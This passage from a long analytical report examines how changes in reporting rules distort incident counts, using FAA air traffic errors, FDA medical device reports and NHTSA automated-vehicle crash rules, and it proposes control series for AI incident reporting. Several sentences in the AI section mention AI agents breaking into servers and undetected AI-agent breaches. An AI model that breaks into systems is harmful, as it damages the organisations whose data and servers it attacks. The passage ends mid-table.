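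Chance also affects the ratio, which is calculated from four counts. If incidents are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each count. For counts of 100, 300, 40 and 60, the estimate is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control series because its counts are smaller.

### Where a control can come from

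A control series can come from automatic detection, because a computer that logs every event past a fixed threshold will keep doing so when the reporting rules change. It can also come from outcomes too severe to miss, such as plane crashes, which the authorities would hear about under any rule. A third source is reports from people or organisations the new rule doesn't cover, since they have no new reason to report.

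GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used other airports as a control when it studied ASDE-X, a runway surveillance system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, installed the system at 35 major airports to show controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground. Reports of runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be, rose 25.6% more at those airports than at all other airports with control towers (95% interval 5% to 50%). Against two narrower groups of airports, the extra rise was 15% and 18%, and both intervals included zero.

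The safest interpretation is that controllers with better equipment noticed more incursions. The extra rise was 37% at airports that had no earlier system and 12% at those replacing one, as we would expect if better detection caused it. Also, about 97% of the incursions were of the less serious kinds, which are easier to miss from a tower. But GAO could not account for weather or changes to runway lighting, and called its results preliminary.

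### The dispute over air traffic control errors

An *operational error* occurs when an air traffic controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The number of reported errors in the United States had been fairly stable for several years, but it rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 (October 2008 to September 2009) to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010.

The FAA credited better reporting, chiefly through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), a voluntary programme that lets controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) dates the programme's start to July 2008 and its arrival at all facilities to October 2010. FAA rules already required controllers to report errors, and ATSAP mainly changed what happened to controllers afterwards. The size of its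 effect is therefore a poor guide to what a new law would do, but both cases raise the same question of whether reports or incidents have increased.

The Department of Transportation (DOT) auditors found a control series inside the FAA. At its high-altitude centres, which guide aircraft between airports, computers had for years raised an alert whenever two aircraft came too close. Towers and the approach facilities around airports relied mostly on people to report errors. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), errors at the centres rose from 353 to 489.

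The same audit found that the definition of an error had changed. A waiver had allowed aircraft landing side by side in Southern California to fly closer together than normal. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight office revoked the waiver and reclassified 147 landings as errors.

| Reported errors | 2009 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |
| High-altitude centres (the control) | 353 | 489 | 39% |
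| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Growth of 42% against 39% gives a capture ratio of about 1.02. If errors at the other facilities had grown as fast as at the centres, those facilities would have reported about 1,220, so better reporting would explain only about 31 of the 653 additional errors. Another 147 are the reclassified landings, and the remaining 475 appear to reflect a real increase in errors. Including the landings would raise the ratio to 1.15, so a decision about one facility in California accounts for most of the apparent improvement in reporting.

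The ratio could lie anywhere from 0.87 to 1.21 by chance alone, so reporting outside the centres may have improved by a fifth or become somewhat worse.

FAA officials gave GAO a different account of the landings, saying that the waiver covered only aircraft landing on instruments and that staff had wrongly applied it to pilots landing by sight. The calculation is the same under either account, because the FAA added landings that nobody had previously counted as errors.

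The auditors concluded only that the rise was linked "in part" to more actual errors, but The Japan Times' *U.S. air traffic control errors spike* (2013) opened by saying that investigators had confirmed a sharp increase in errors.

### An unusual baseline

The calculation starts from 2009, which was an odd year at the centres. GAO's quarterly counts for towers and approach facilities add up to 885 errors in fiscal 2008. The national total that year was 1,349, so the centres must have had about 464. (For 2009 and 2010, the same subtraction comes within ten of the auditors' own figures for the centres.)

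| Fiscal year | Centres | All other facilities, without the 147 landings | Capture ratio since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 464 | about 885 | 1 |
| 2009 | 353 | 881 | 1.31 |
| 2010 | 489 | 1,251 | 1.34 |

Recorded errors at the centres fell by about a quarter in 2009 and then returned to slightly above their 2008 level. At towers and approach facilities, they hardly changed in 2009. If true errors moved in parallel, they fell by about a quarter everywhere, and better reporting hid the fall at towers and approach facilities. The timing fits this explanation, because the voluntary programme began in July 2008. Fiscal 2008 is the better baseline because most of it came before the programme. The capture ratio from 2008 to 2010 is 1.34, with an interval from about 1.15 to 1.57.

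The centres may also have had a good year in 2009 that other facilities didn't share. In that case, true errors did not move in parallel, and neither 1.02 nor 1.34 is reliable.

GAO made a similar comparison over a longer period, using errors per million flights handled. From early 2008 to early 2011, the rate rose by 97% at towers and approach facilities and by 13% at the centres, for a capture ratio of about 1.7. The longer period includes more of the FAA's reporting changes, such as the removal of controllers' names from its central error database in July 2009, and gives real differences more time to develop. The rate at towers and approach facilities had already climbed from 6.8 to 9.5 in the five quarters before the voluntary programme began, so the programme can't have caused all of the long-term growth. A proper check for parallel trends would compare that rise with the change at the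 centres over the same five quarters.

### Did measurement at the centres really stay the same?

The voluntary programme covered the centres too. Their computers raised the alerts, but staff investigated each one and decided whether it was a controller error, a pilot error or nothing reportable. FAA officials told GAO that the centres had begun to ask for fewer incidents to be reclassified, perhaps because controllers trusted that nobody would punish them. Some of the 39% rise could therefore come from a change in classification. In the extreme case, if the whole rise came from that change and true errors stayed level everywhere, capture at the other facilities rose by 42%.

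An earlier audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), suggests there was little misclassification to correct. Auditors reviewed 143 alerts at five centres, all of which staff had blamed on pilots or dismissed. They disagreed with one, and it was too minor to count as an operational error. This supports the control, but not conclusively, because the auditors did not choose the alerts at random and even 1% of a very large number of alerts could be a lot of errors.

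The airspace also differs. At high altitude, aircraft must stay five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 to 2,000 feet vertically, while near an airport the usual limits are three miles and 1,000 feet. The FAA had also become stricter about how pilots repeat back instructions, including instructions to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. If this change had more effect around airports, errors would rise more there than at the centres.

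The most serious errors, in which aircraft kept less than 34% of the required distance, can serve as a second control because people are less likely to have missed them. Their number rose from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. Comparing them with all other errors, again without the 147 landings, gives a capture ratio of 1.2 for 2009 to 2010 but 1.03 for 2009 to 2011. The counts are too small to support a firm conclusion, since the first ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.9.

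Even serious events can be missing from an official count. By June 2011, controllers had filed 253 voluntary reports of potentially hazardous events, and GAO found that 74 of those events were not in the FAA's official database.

### The replies

In *Air Traffic Control Safety Oversight*, FAA head Randolph Babbitt (2011) told senators that better recording and a better safety culture were "at least partially responsible" for the rise. He pointed out that airlines' safety data had grown at least tenfold after they introduced confidential reporting and better flight recorders.

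He also acknowledged that the official count leaves out voluntary reports. The programme could therefore raise the count only indirectly, by making controllers more willing to also tell their supervisors. It could even lower the count, because filing a voluntary report met most of a controller's obligation to report. The next year, assistant inspector general Guzzetti (2012) testified in *The State of Aviation Safety and FAA's Oversight of the National Airspace* that his office had found no evidence that the programme was the main cause.

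Rinaldi (2011), the president of the controllers' union, argued in *Air Traffic Control Safety Oversight* that controllers were likely to report errors both ways. He also attributed much of the rise in the least serious category, from 618 to 1,059, to new software that detects errors around airports to a hundredth of a mile. This is hard to believe because, according to Guzzetti, most facilities had to check only two hours of the software's data a month, or about 0.3% of the time. For such checks to add even 100 errors a year, there would have to be about 33,000 errors a year to find.

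Rinaldi's best argument is about quotas. Each facility had a limit on errors, and exceeding it could hurt the manager's evaluation and pay. Removing the quotas could plausibly have brought many hidden errors into the count, but the sources disagree about when they were removed. Rinaldi says August 2008, which would fit an improvement in reporting during fiscal 2009. GAO says July 2010, in which case the change could have affected fiscal 2010 only in its last three months.

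The union did not claim that reporting explained everything, and Rinaldi acknowledged that hiring 7,800 new controllers in five years had strained the system. Trainees made up 26% of the workforce at the Atlanta centre and 20% at Chicago's approach facility, so this strain would have shown up in both the control series and the affected series.

FAA officials told GAO that the programme itself might have caused more errors by making controllers feel less personally accountable and so take more risks. A control series can't reveal this effect if the reform covers both series, because the extra errors would appear in both.

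The union NATCA replied to the 2012 audit of the programme in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, saying that much of the programme's data might otherwise have remained unknown. That is a good reason to have the programme, but it doesn't explain a rise in a count that excludes those data.

Neither side found a firm explanation for the rise. FAA's *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2012* calls the cause unclear, and Guzzetti (2013), in *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives*, told senators that the reason was unknown. Unless classification at the centres changed a great deal, the evidence supports the auditors' limited claim that some of the 2010 rise was real. It doesn't support the stronger claim that reporting hardly mattered, which depends on using 2009 as the baseline.

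### Possible controls for AI incidents

Automated monitoring logs are the closest AI equivalent of the computers at the high-altitude centres. A developer could run the same detector, with the same settings, on a fixed share of its models' activity before and after a reporting duty begins. Suppose the number of confirmed incidents in this log rises from 200 to 260 while reports to the regulator rise from 10 to 54. Incidents in the log have grown by a factor of 1.3 and reports by a factor of 5.4, so the capture ratio is 5.4 / 1.3, or about 4.2.

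Developers will usually want to improve their detectors, but such a log stops being a control once they do. In 2012, for example, the FAA changed its reporting rules and began using automatic detection at all its radar facilities around airports. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* reports that incidents rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year, which the FAA attributed mainly to the new method. The two totals may not count the same things, since Guzzetti estimated that at most 2,509 of the 2012 incidents were operational errors under the old definition. To keep a control, a developer that improves its detector has to run the old one alongside it.

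People also have to check what the detector finds. According to the FAA, its staff reviewed 99,792 records between January and September 2012 and confirmed that aircraft had come too close in 2,692 of them, fewer than 3%. When reviewers reject so many records, a small change in their standards can change the total considerably. A new law might cause such a change if company lawyers began to advise the reviewers. To guard against this, the same reviewers could grade a mixture of old and new records without seeing the dates.

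Even a stable detector may miss new kinds of misbehaviour when the developer replaces the model. The log also covers only what a model does on the company's own systems. It could be a good control for break-ins by AI agents but useless for unfair decisions by recruitment software, which become visible only when someone compares the applicants.

For some technologies, deaths are harder to miss than other incidents. When a robot crushes a worker, the authorities will investigate regardless of what AI laws require. But when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the death certificate won't mention the chatbot. A relative has to find the conversations and tell somebody. If a reporting duty or a famous lawsuit makes relatives more likely to look, the number of recorded AI-related deaths will rise even if the actual number doesn't, so deaths no longer work as a control.

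Deaths may also be too rare to give a precise estimate. If deaths in the control series rise from four to six while reports rise from 10 to 54, the capture ratio is 3.6, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 15. Deaths may also follow a different trend from other incidents. Better safeguards in chatbots could reduce suicides while coding agents break into more servers, and dividing reports by deaths would then count the additional break-ins as better reporting.

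Systems outside a new reporting duty, such as older high-risk systems in the EU or models below California's computing threshold, could also serve as a control series. An analyst would need a record of their incidents that does not depend on the duty, and would have to allow for the decline in their use as companies replace them.

The larger problem is spillover, because a company that trains staff to recognise serious incidents for the European authorities will probably also notice more incidents with its exempt products and in other countries. The control series then captures a larger share of incidents, and the calculation understates the effect of the reporting duty. Small developers that sell only outside the EU would be less affected, but their systems may have little in common with those of the largest companies.

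Reports required by older laws could also serve as controls. An organisation that loses personal data in an attack by an AI agent must report the breach under the GDPR, regardless of the AI Act. The number of such breaches could show whether attacks by AI agents are becoming more common, but only if the victims detect them (the two that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had not) and recognise that an AI was responsible. For automated vehicles, California's collision reports are a more usable control, because they continued under their own rules when the federal reporting threshold changed.

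No single AI series is likely to be as good a control as the FAA's high-altitude centres, and even with those, changing the baseline year moved the estimate from 1.02 to 1.34. A control for the EU's duty on stand-alone high-risk systems should therefore cover more than one year before the duty starts.

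## Medical devices: breaks that do not match the legal date

Analysts who study a reporting requirement usually look for a jump in reports on the day the law took effect. The US record for medical devices is a good test of that approach because manufacturers have had to report harm to the FDA since 1984, and Congress and the agency have changed the rules several times since. Most of the dates below come from the legal history in the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014).

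| Date | What changed | What the count did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Manufacturers must report | Rose about sevenfold, quickly |
| November 1991 | Hospitals and nursing homes must report | Was already rising |
| July 1996 | Detailed, enforceable rules for both groups | Was probably lower by 1998 |
| August 2015 | Manufacturers must file electronically | Stayed flat from 2014 to 2016 |
| 2018 | Manufacturers may summarise many malfunctions in one report | Rose 12% that year, and faster later |
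| June 2019 | The FDA ends an older kind of summary report | Rose 27% that year |

Only the first legal date coincides with a clear jump in reports. The largest recent single-year increase, 45%, came in 2022, when no new reporting duty began.

### A fast jump and slow compliance

Before the 1984 rule, the FDA relied on voluntary reports and received about 2,500 a year. The rule required reports of deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In the rule's first three years, the agency received about 18,000 reports a year, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989).

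The rise came quickly. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* gives no yearly counts for the 1980s, but it lists the size of each year's file, which is a crude substitute. The file for 1985 is 10 megabytes, and the next four years' files are each between 11 and 14.

A count that jumps and then stays level for years looks like the record of an industry that has learned to comply. This industry hadn't. Bowsher (1989), in *Medical Devices*, told Congress as head of GAO that only a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. When FDA inspectors first checked firms for compliance, a third of those they visited did not know that the rule existed. (The inspectors did not choose the firms at random, so the share in the whole industry could have been higher or lower.)

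The share of incidents that went unreported could have been lower than three-quarters. Among the inspected firms, 37% had received no complaints about their devices. Ten devices accounted for about 63% of reports, and heart and circulation devices accounted for about half. The makers of the riskiest products may have complied early, while makers of low-risk products such as bandages had little to report.

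The FDA could not check this, because firms sent nothing whether they had no incidents, ignored the rule or had never heard of it. GAO proposed that every manufacturer file a yearly statement giving its number of reports or declaring that it knew of no reportable events. Congress included a version of this requirement in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, and the FDA included it in its detailed 1995 rules. Manufacturers objected that signing such a statement might expose them to lawsuits, and a 1997 law suspended the requirement.

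Late compliance may also have raised the count long after 1984. FDA officials attributed part of a large increase in the 1990s to manufacturers finally obeying the 1984 rule. If they were right, the rule produced a jump in 1985 and contributed to a second rise six or more years later. An analyst whose model allows the rule only one jump would attribute that second rise to whatever law was new at the time.

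### How fewer than 1% of hospital problems reached the FDA

GAO measured how poor reporting was just before the first reporting duty began. It surveyed a national sample of community hospitals about problems in 1984 with 10 kinds of device, including infusion pumps and replacement heart valves. Whenever a hospital had reported a problem to an outside organisation, GAO asked that organisation whether it had received the report and passed it on, and followed the trail until it ended.

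The survey's results, scaled up to all such hospitals, came to 1,175 problems. Chelimsky (1987), who directed the work, told Congress in *Medical Devices* that hospitals had reported 51% of these problems to someone outside the hospital. Manufacturers' central files held 12%, and the FDA's files held less than 1%. Hospital staff made 83% of their reports by word of mouth, often to a sales representative or a regional office, and many of the reports went no further.

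These figures split the capture probability into three steps. About half of the problems that staff noticed were reported outside the hospital, about a quarter of those reached the manufacturer's central files, and fewer than one in twelve of those reached the FDA.

The 1984 rule applied only to manufacturers, so it directly affected only the last step. If manufacturers had forwarded everything in their central files, the FDA would have learned of at most 12% of the problems, and the capture ratio would have been more than 12. Reports rose about sevenfold. If the number of problems had stayed the same, the capture probability would have risen from under 1% to under about 7%, and more than nine in ten problems would still have gone unreported to the FDA.

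This is only a rough calculation. GAO chose devices that experts considered troublesome and asked each hospital about one significant problem, not all of them, so the 1% figure doesn't describe every device. Many of the problems would also have fallen outside the new rule, since only 9% had injured a patient and 37% could have caused serious injury or death. But GAO understood the limit that the reporting chain imposed, and in *Medical Devices* (1986) it expected the new rule to improve matters only slightly.

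The survey found that hospitals were less likely to tell an outsider about a problem if it had injured a patient, and one of the problems they didn't disclose involved a death. Staff almost certainly noticed the death, but they may have feared being blamed for it. FDA officials and the medical community both later said that liability deterred reporting, especially when staff had used the device wrongly. This makes it harder to use severe outcomes as a control series, because the fact that severe incidents are easier to detect helps little if people are also less willing to report them.

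### The hospitals' duty and the breast implants

The 1990 Act required hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities to report as well, in an attempt to fix the first steps of the reporting chain. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compares the four fiscal years up to September 1990 with the four that followed. Manufacturers' reports rose from about 19,000 a year to more than 70,600.

The hospitals' duty is an obvious explanation, but the timing is wrong. The Act became law in November 1990, and hospitals did not have to report until 28 November 1991. The first of GAO's four later years had ended two months before that. The FDA's yearly files had also been growing since before the duty, from 14 megabytes in 1989 to 18 in 1990 and 30 in 1991. (File size seems to be a fair guide here. The files for 1991–94 are together 3.6 times as large as those for 1987–90, and manufacturers' reports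 rose 3.8-fold.)

Silicone breast implants account for much of the rise. They were the subject of nearly a third of manufacturers' reports in fiscal 1992–94. GAO gives no share for 1991, so the count without implants depends on the share assumed for that year.

| Manufacturers' reports, yearly average | Reports | Compared with 1987–90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–90 | 18,800 | 1 |
| 1991–94, all | 70,700 | 3.8 |
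| 1991–94, if a third concerned implants in all four years | about 47,000 | 2.5 |
| 1991–94, if none did in 1991 | about 51,000 | 2.7 |

The last row assumes 43,000 reports in 1991, a number estimated from the file sizes. On that assumption, implants explain about two-fifths of the increase. The true share may be a little lower, because some reports from before 1991 probably also concerned implants, and the calculation does not subtract them.

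Without the implants, reports still rose by a factor of at least two and a half. Better compliance with the 1984 rule could explain some of this rise, as the FDA believed. Greater use of devices could also explain some of it, since the number of US device firms nearly tripled over about 15 years, from 5,900 to 16,900. Excluding the implants makes sense when estimating how much the law improved reporting, but not when studying harm to patients, because the implants were the most reported product of the decade.

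Hospitals sent few reports. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast that requiring hospitals to report would add about 40,000 reports a year, but the FDA received an average of 3,200 a year from them. At least 57% of those were reports the Act did not require.

That comparison makes the hospitals look worse than they were. The Act required them to report deaths to the FDA but serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then had to report to the FDA itself. A hospital that followed the law would mostly have raised the manufacturers' count. Until 1996 manufacturers did not have to identify who had told them of an injury, so nobody can tell how many of the extra 52,000 reports a year began with a hospital obeying the new law.

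Deaths are a cleaner test because hospitals had to report them directly to the FDA. In fiscal 1992–95, hospitals and other facilities reported 978 deaths, while manufacturers reported 5,976. An FDA official called the difference a gross estimate of possible under-reporting. The estimate is rough partly because the two groups followed different reporting rules. Manufacturers had to pass on every event a health professional reported to them, even if they were sure their device was not responsible, while hospitals had to report only deaths in which they thought a device might have played a part.

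Many facilities did not know about the law. In 1992 the FDA sent its provisional rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals, yet a survey in three states the next year found that only 46% of 468 facilities knew they had to report. The agency also examined the written reporting procedures of 119 facilities and found that only nine matched its guidance. One official suspected that facilities had lost or discarded the material, or that staff who had read it had since changed jobs.

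The guidance was not binding. The Act's basic requirements applied from November 1991, but the detailed rules that the FDA could enforce took effect only on 31 July 1996. An analyst could therefore date the hospitals' duty to 1990, 1991 or 1996, and choosing 1996 may make the duty appear to have reduced reporting. The FDA received about 100,000 reports in 1995, while its public database, in a new format by then, holds 63,440 device records for 1998 and 52,880 for 1999.

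The fall in reporting may be real, although stricter rules would not normally reduce reporting and the two sets of figures may not count the same things. The 1996 rules let manufacturers decide whether their device had caused an event, whereas previously they had to forward everything they received from health professionals. In 1997 the FDA began accepting some reports in summary form and left them out of the public database. Reports about implants had probably also become less frequent.

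### Sixteenfold growth without a new duty

Between 2000 and 2014, the yearly number of device records in the public database rose from 53,114 to 863,841, an average of 22% a year. Congress and the FDA imposed no major new reporting duty in that time, and some of their changes loosened existing requirements. In 2000 the FDA changed its rules to match a law that had freed domestic distributors from reporting, and in 2008 it dropped a requirement for background reports on each device.

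Doctors and patients were using more devices, but probably not sixteen times as many. Easier filing may have helped. From 2008 manufacturers could choose to file electronically, and large ones could send batches of reports from their complaint databases. Reports grew by an average of 18% a year from 2000 to 2008 and 28% a year from 2008 to 2014. The faster growth is consistent with easier filing producing more reports, though the count had already risen by 43% in 2007, before electronic filing was available.

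Electronic filing became compulsory for manufacturers and importers on 14 August 2015. The rule changed the format of reports but not which events they had to report. Hospitals could still file on paper, because they sent few reports and the FDA was concerned about the cost to them.

The database has 863,841 device records for 2014, 862,910 for 2015 and 868,406 for 2016. Extending the earlier growth of 22% a year gives about 1.29 million for 2016. The actual count is a third lower, so an analyst using an interrupted time series centred on August 2015 could conclude that compulsory electronic filing had suppressed a third of all reports.

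That is very unlikely. Manufacturers had seven years to switch voluntarily, and those with the most reports had the most to gain from switching early. Most of the effect probably came before the legal date, and the growth then paused for some other reason.

Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database*, grouped the public database's reports from 1991 to 2022 by sender. They found a marked spike in voluntary reports in 2015 and suggest that the electronic rule may have contributed. But the rule placed no obligation on people who report voluntarily, such as patients and nurses. Publicity or a more convenient form could have reached them at the same time, or the timing could have been a coincidence.

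### One report, many malfunctions

If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's database holds four records of it. But a manufacturer can also describe hundreds of similar malfunctions in one *summary report*, in which case there are far fewer reports than incidents.

Suppose a pump has 1,000 malfunctions of the same kind every year, and the manufacturer reports 600 of them individually. It then switches to quarterly summaries and, because these take much less work, covers 900 malfunctions a year. Someone counting reports would think the problem had almost vanished, because the number of reports falls from 600 to four a year, even though the number of reported malfunctions rises by half.

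The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that entries have a field for the number of events each report summarises, so an analyst can count events instead of reports. But the same page rules out using the data to evaluate changes in event rates over time.

Two summary reporting programmes have affected the totals. The Alternative Summary Reporting programme ran from 1997 to June 2019 and covered well-known problems with particular devices, though almost never deaths. Manufacturers sent the FDA lists of events, containing more than six million records in total. The FDA kept these lists out of the public database and did not publish them anywhere until 2019. The Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting programme began in 2018, and its reports do appear in the database.

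The old lists matter a great deal for the trend. Their yearly files total about 750 megabytes and hold just over six million records, or roughly 8,000 per megabyte, so we can estimate each year's record count from its file size.

| Year | Device records in the public database | Records outside it (estimate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 864,000 | 450,000 | 1.31 million |
| 2016 | 868,000 | 540,000 | 1.41 million |
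| 2018 | 1,050,000 | 180,000 | 1.23 million |
| 2019 | 1,333,000 | under 10,000 | 1.34 million |
| 2022 | 2,950,000 | none | 2.95 million |

From 2016 to 2019 the public count rose by 54%, but the total including hidden records fell slightly. Much of the apparent surge may therefore have come from manufacturers moving reports from a private channel to a public one. This move was well under way by 2018, a year before the FDA formally ended the programme, so even this administrative break came before its official date.

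The estimates are rough because some old records are longer than others and some are updates to earlier ones. From 2017 the FDA also required a companion report in the public database stating the total number of events on each list. Adding these totals to the events on the lists would count the same events twice.

The hidden lists could also produce a break. Their file for 2005 is 14 megabytes and their file for 2006 is 52, which suggests about 300,000 more records in 2006 than in 2005. The public count rose by only about 21,000. A researcher using the public database in 2010 could not have known that most of the 2006 increase was in the hidden lists.

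The public count more than doubled in the three years after 2019. The move between channels cannot explain this growth, because almost no reports were left outside the public count by then. Mishali and colleagues link the rise in manufacturers' reporting to the 2018 programme and put the peak at 3,135,501 events in 2022. That is more than the FDA's 2,949,901 device records from all reporters for the same year, so the two figures are apparently in different units.

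A link with the 2018 programme is possible but odd, because summaries should reduce the number of reports unless they lead firms to disclose many more malfunctions. If they did, the programme captured more malfunctions, and the number of reports understates the increase. Greater use of devices that generate many complaints, such as glucose monitors, would also raise the count. Mishali and colleagues say only that the changes around 2015 and 2018 may be linked to the rules.

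The count fell 21% to 2.34 million in 2023, then rose to 2.89 million by 2025. Neither the peak nor the drop coincides with a legal date.

### Late reports from a few firms

Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often manufacturers met this limit. For the 4.43 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022, they compared the date the firm said it had learned of the event with the date the report arrived.

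| Time from learning of the event to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the figures and opens with the claim that firms filed more than 1.2 million reports late. That number includes the reports with unusable dates, some of which were probably on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with valid dates, were demonstrably late.

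Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old. Firms that are merely slow with paperwork would tend to miss a 30-day limit by days or weeks, so these reports look more like batches of old cases. Everhart and colleagues could not establish why firms reported late. These very late reports also explain how manufacturers could take an average of 80 days to report a death and 89 to report a malfunction, as Mishali and colleagues found, even though most reports are on time.

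More than half of the late reports, over 300,000, came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. That is nearly as many as all manufacturers together sent in an average three months of the study. If those three firms had cleared their backlogs in the same quarter, that quarter's national count could have almost doubled without any additional incidents.

The study probably understates the delays because it selected reports by the date they arrived. An event that a firm learned of in 2021 but had not reported by the end of 2022 does not appear in it.

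In the simplest standard correction for reporting delay, an analyst who knows that 89% of reports usually arrive within six months divides the six-month count by 0.89 to estimate the final count. This works only while the pattern of delay stays the same. If a handful of firms determine that pattern, one firm can change the percentage for the whole country when it hires more staff or receives a warning from the regulator.

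### Correcting a series with several partial breaks

For medical devices, the segmented model would need a separate term for each rule, and each term would have to phase in as reporters start to comply. For the hospitals' duty to report, the only data on this phase-in come from the survey in which 46% of facilities knew of the law in 1993, and facilities that knew of it did not necessarily comply.

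Without better data on compliance, a long phase-in is almost impossible to distinguish from a trend. If manufacturers' compliance with the 1984 rule rose steadily for a decade, the rule's effect on the logarithm of the count would be close to a straight line. Steady growth in device use would have a similar effect.

Uncertainty also grows with each break. Suppose an analyst compares 1984 with 2025 across five changes in reporting, and knows each capture ratio to within a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors are all in the same direction, for example because device use grew faster than the analyst assumed throughout, the combined error could reach a factor of about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

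A backlog at the regulator can create a false break where an analyst expects a real one. Between March 1994 and April 1995, the FDA set aside about 48,900 malfunction reports because it lacked the money for data entry and gave priority to deaths and injuries. It did not enter many of the malfunction reports until 1996. In a copy of the database made in 1995, malfunctions would seem to decline. In a series arranged by date of entry, tens of thousands of old reports would appear in 1996, the year the enforceable rules took effect. The database now records both when the event happened and when the FDA received the report, and an analyst should use one of those dates instead of the date of entry.

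Concentration of reports in a few firms is easier to deal with if the data identify the firms. Suppose 100 firms send 1,000 reports a month, and one of them sends 400. That firm then starts reporting malfunctions individually instead of in summaries, which raises its total to 1,000 and the national count to 1,600. The model estimates a capture ratio of 1.6 for the whole industry, although the other 99 firms have changed nothing. The error bars may also be too narrow, because the 600 extra reports all result from one decision.

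Fitting the model to each large firm separately, or repeating the analysis with each one left out in turn, would expose this immediately. Leaving out a single product is a similar check, and for the early 1990s it lowers the rise in manufacturers' reports from 3.8-fold to about 2.6-fold. The FDA's files allow these checks because they name the manufacturer and the device. California's summaries of AI incidents will not allow them because they are anonymised.

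## Automated vehicles: when the reporting threshold moves

One AI-related reporting duty already has public records, with company names, from before and after a rule change. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that partly or fully drive themselves. NHTSA narrowed these rules, known as the Standing General Order, on 16 June 2025. Reported crashes seem to have risen since then for both kinds of technology the order covers, even though a narrower rule should reduce the count.

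### Which crashes count

An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all of the driving under at least some conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance*, which Tesla and many other carmakers sell, steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention throughout. In both cases, a crash counts only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

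The original order applied to 108 companies, according to Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021), and the current order lists 106. The table draws on NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which logs the 2023 changes, and *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| | From June 2021 | From 15 May 2023 | From 16 June 2025 |
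|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Same | Same, but a tow-away alone no longer counts, and a vehicle must have hit the pedestrian or cyclist |
| Automated driving | Every crash with any damage or injury | Same | Serious crashes, including tow-aways; minor ones if damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something |
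| Deadline, serious crashes | 1 day | 1 day, or 5 for a tow-away or airbag alone | 5 days |
| Deadline, minor crashes | 15th of the next month | Same | Same |
| Several companies responsible | Each reports | Each reports and names the others | Usually only one reports |
| Nothing to report | Monthly filing to confirm it | Same | No filing |

The 2023 amendment mostly changed the deadlines and the form, but the 2025 amendment changed which crashes count. For example, a crash in which another driver scrapes a parked robotaxi and does $400 of damage would have counted before June 2025 but no longer does.

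### Driver assistance: a narrower rule and more reports

When NHTSA announced the change, many people expected Tesla's numbers to fall, and the analyst Sam Abuelsamid predicted a significant drop. An Associated Press review published by Carrier Management (2025) found 1,040 driver-assistance crashes in the previous 12 months, more than 800 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA replied that only 8% of reported crashes had qualified solely because a vehicle needed towing. Removing 8% of the 1,040 crashes would leave about 957.

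NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the agency's required estimate of the paperwork this order imposes. The agency expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, which it says is consistent with the number received under the new rules. That is nearly four times the earlier figure of 957.

The real increase could be smaller, because the estimate includes projections of growing use and "consistent with" allows for considerable error. NHTSA also changed its public charts, which used to classify crashes by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system and now classify them by which system was switched on, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a car had both automated driving and driver assistance but was using only driver assistance, its crash would move from one chart to the other.

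Still, an 8% cut is small compared with this growth. An analyst who had only the two totals might conclude that the amendment had widened the rule. Without mileage data, the analyst couldn't tell how much of the rise came from greater use.

### Automated driving: more crashes, fewer reports of each

Researchers studying automated driving have counted crashes instead of reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cleaned the federal records up to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, merged the files from before and after the rule change, up to August 2026. Both studies removed duplicates and events outside the order's intended scope, such as bumps in car parks. Jang splits the published totals at the end of 2024, five and a half months before the rule changed.

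| Period | Distinct crashes | Monthly average |
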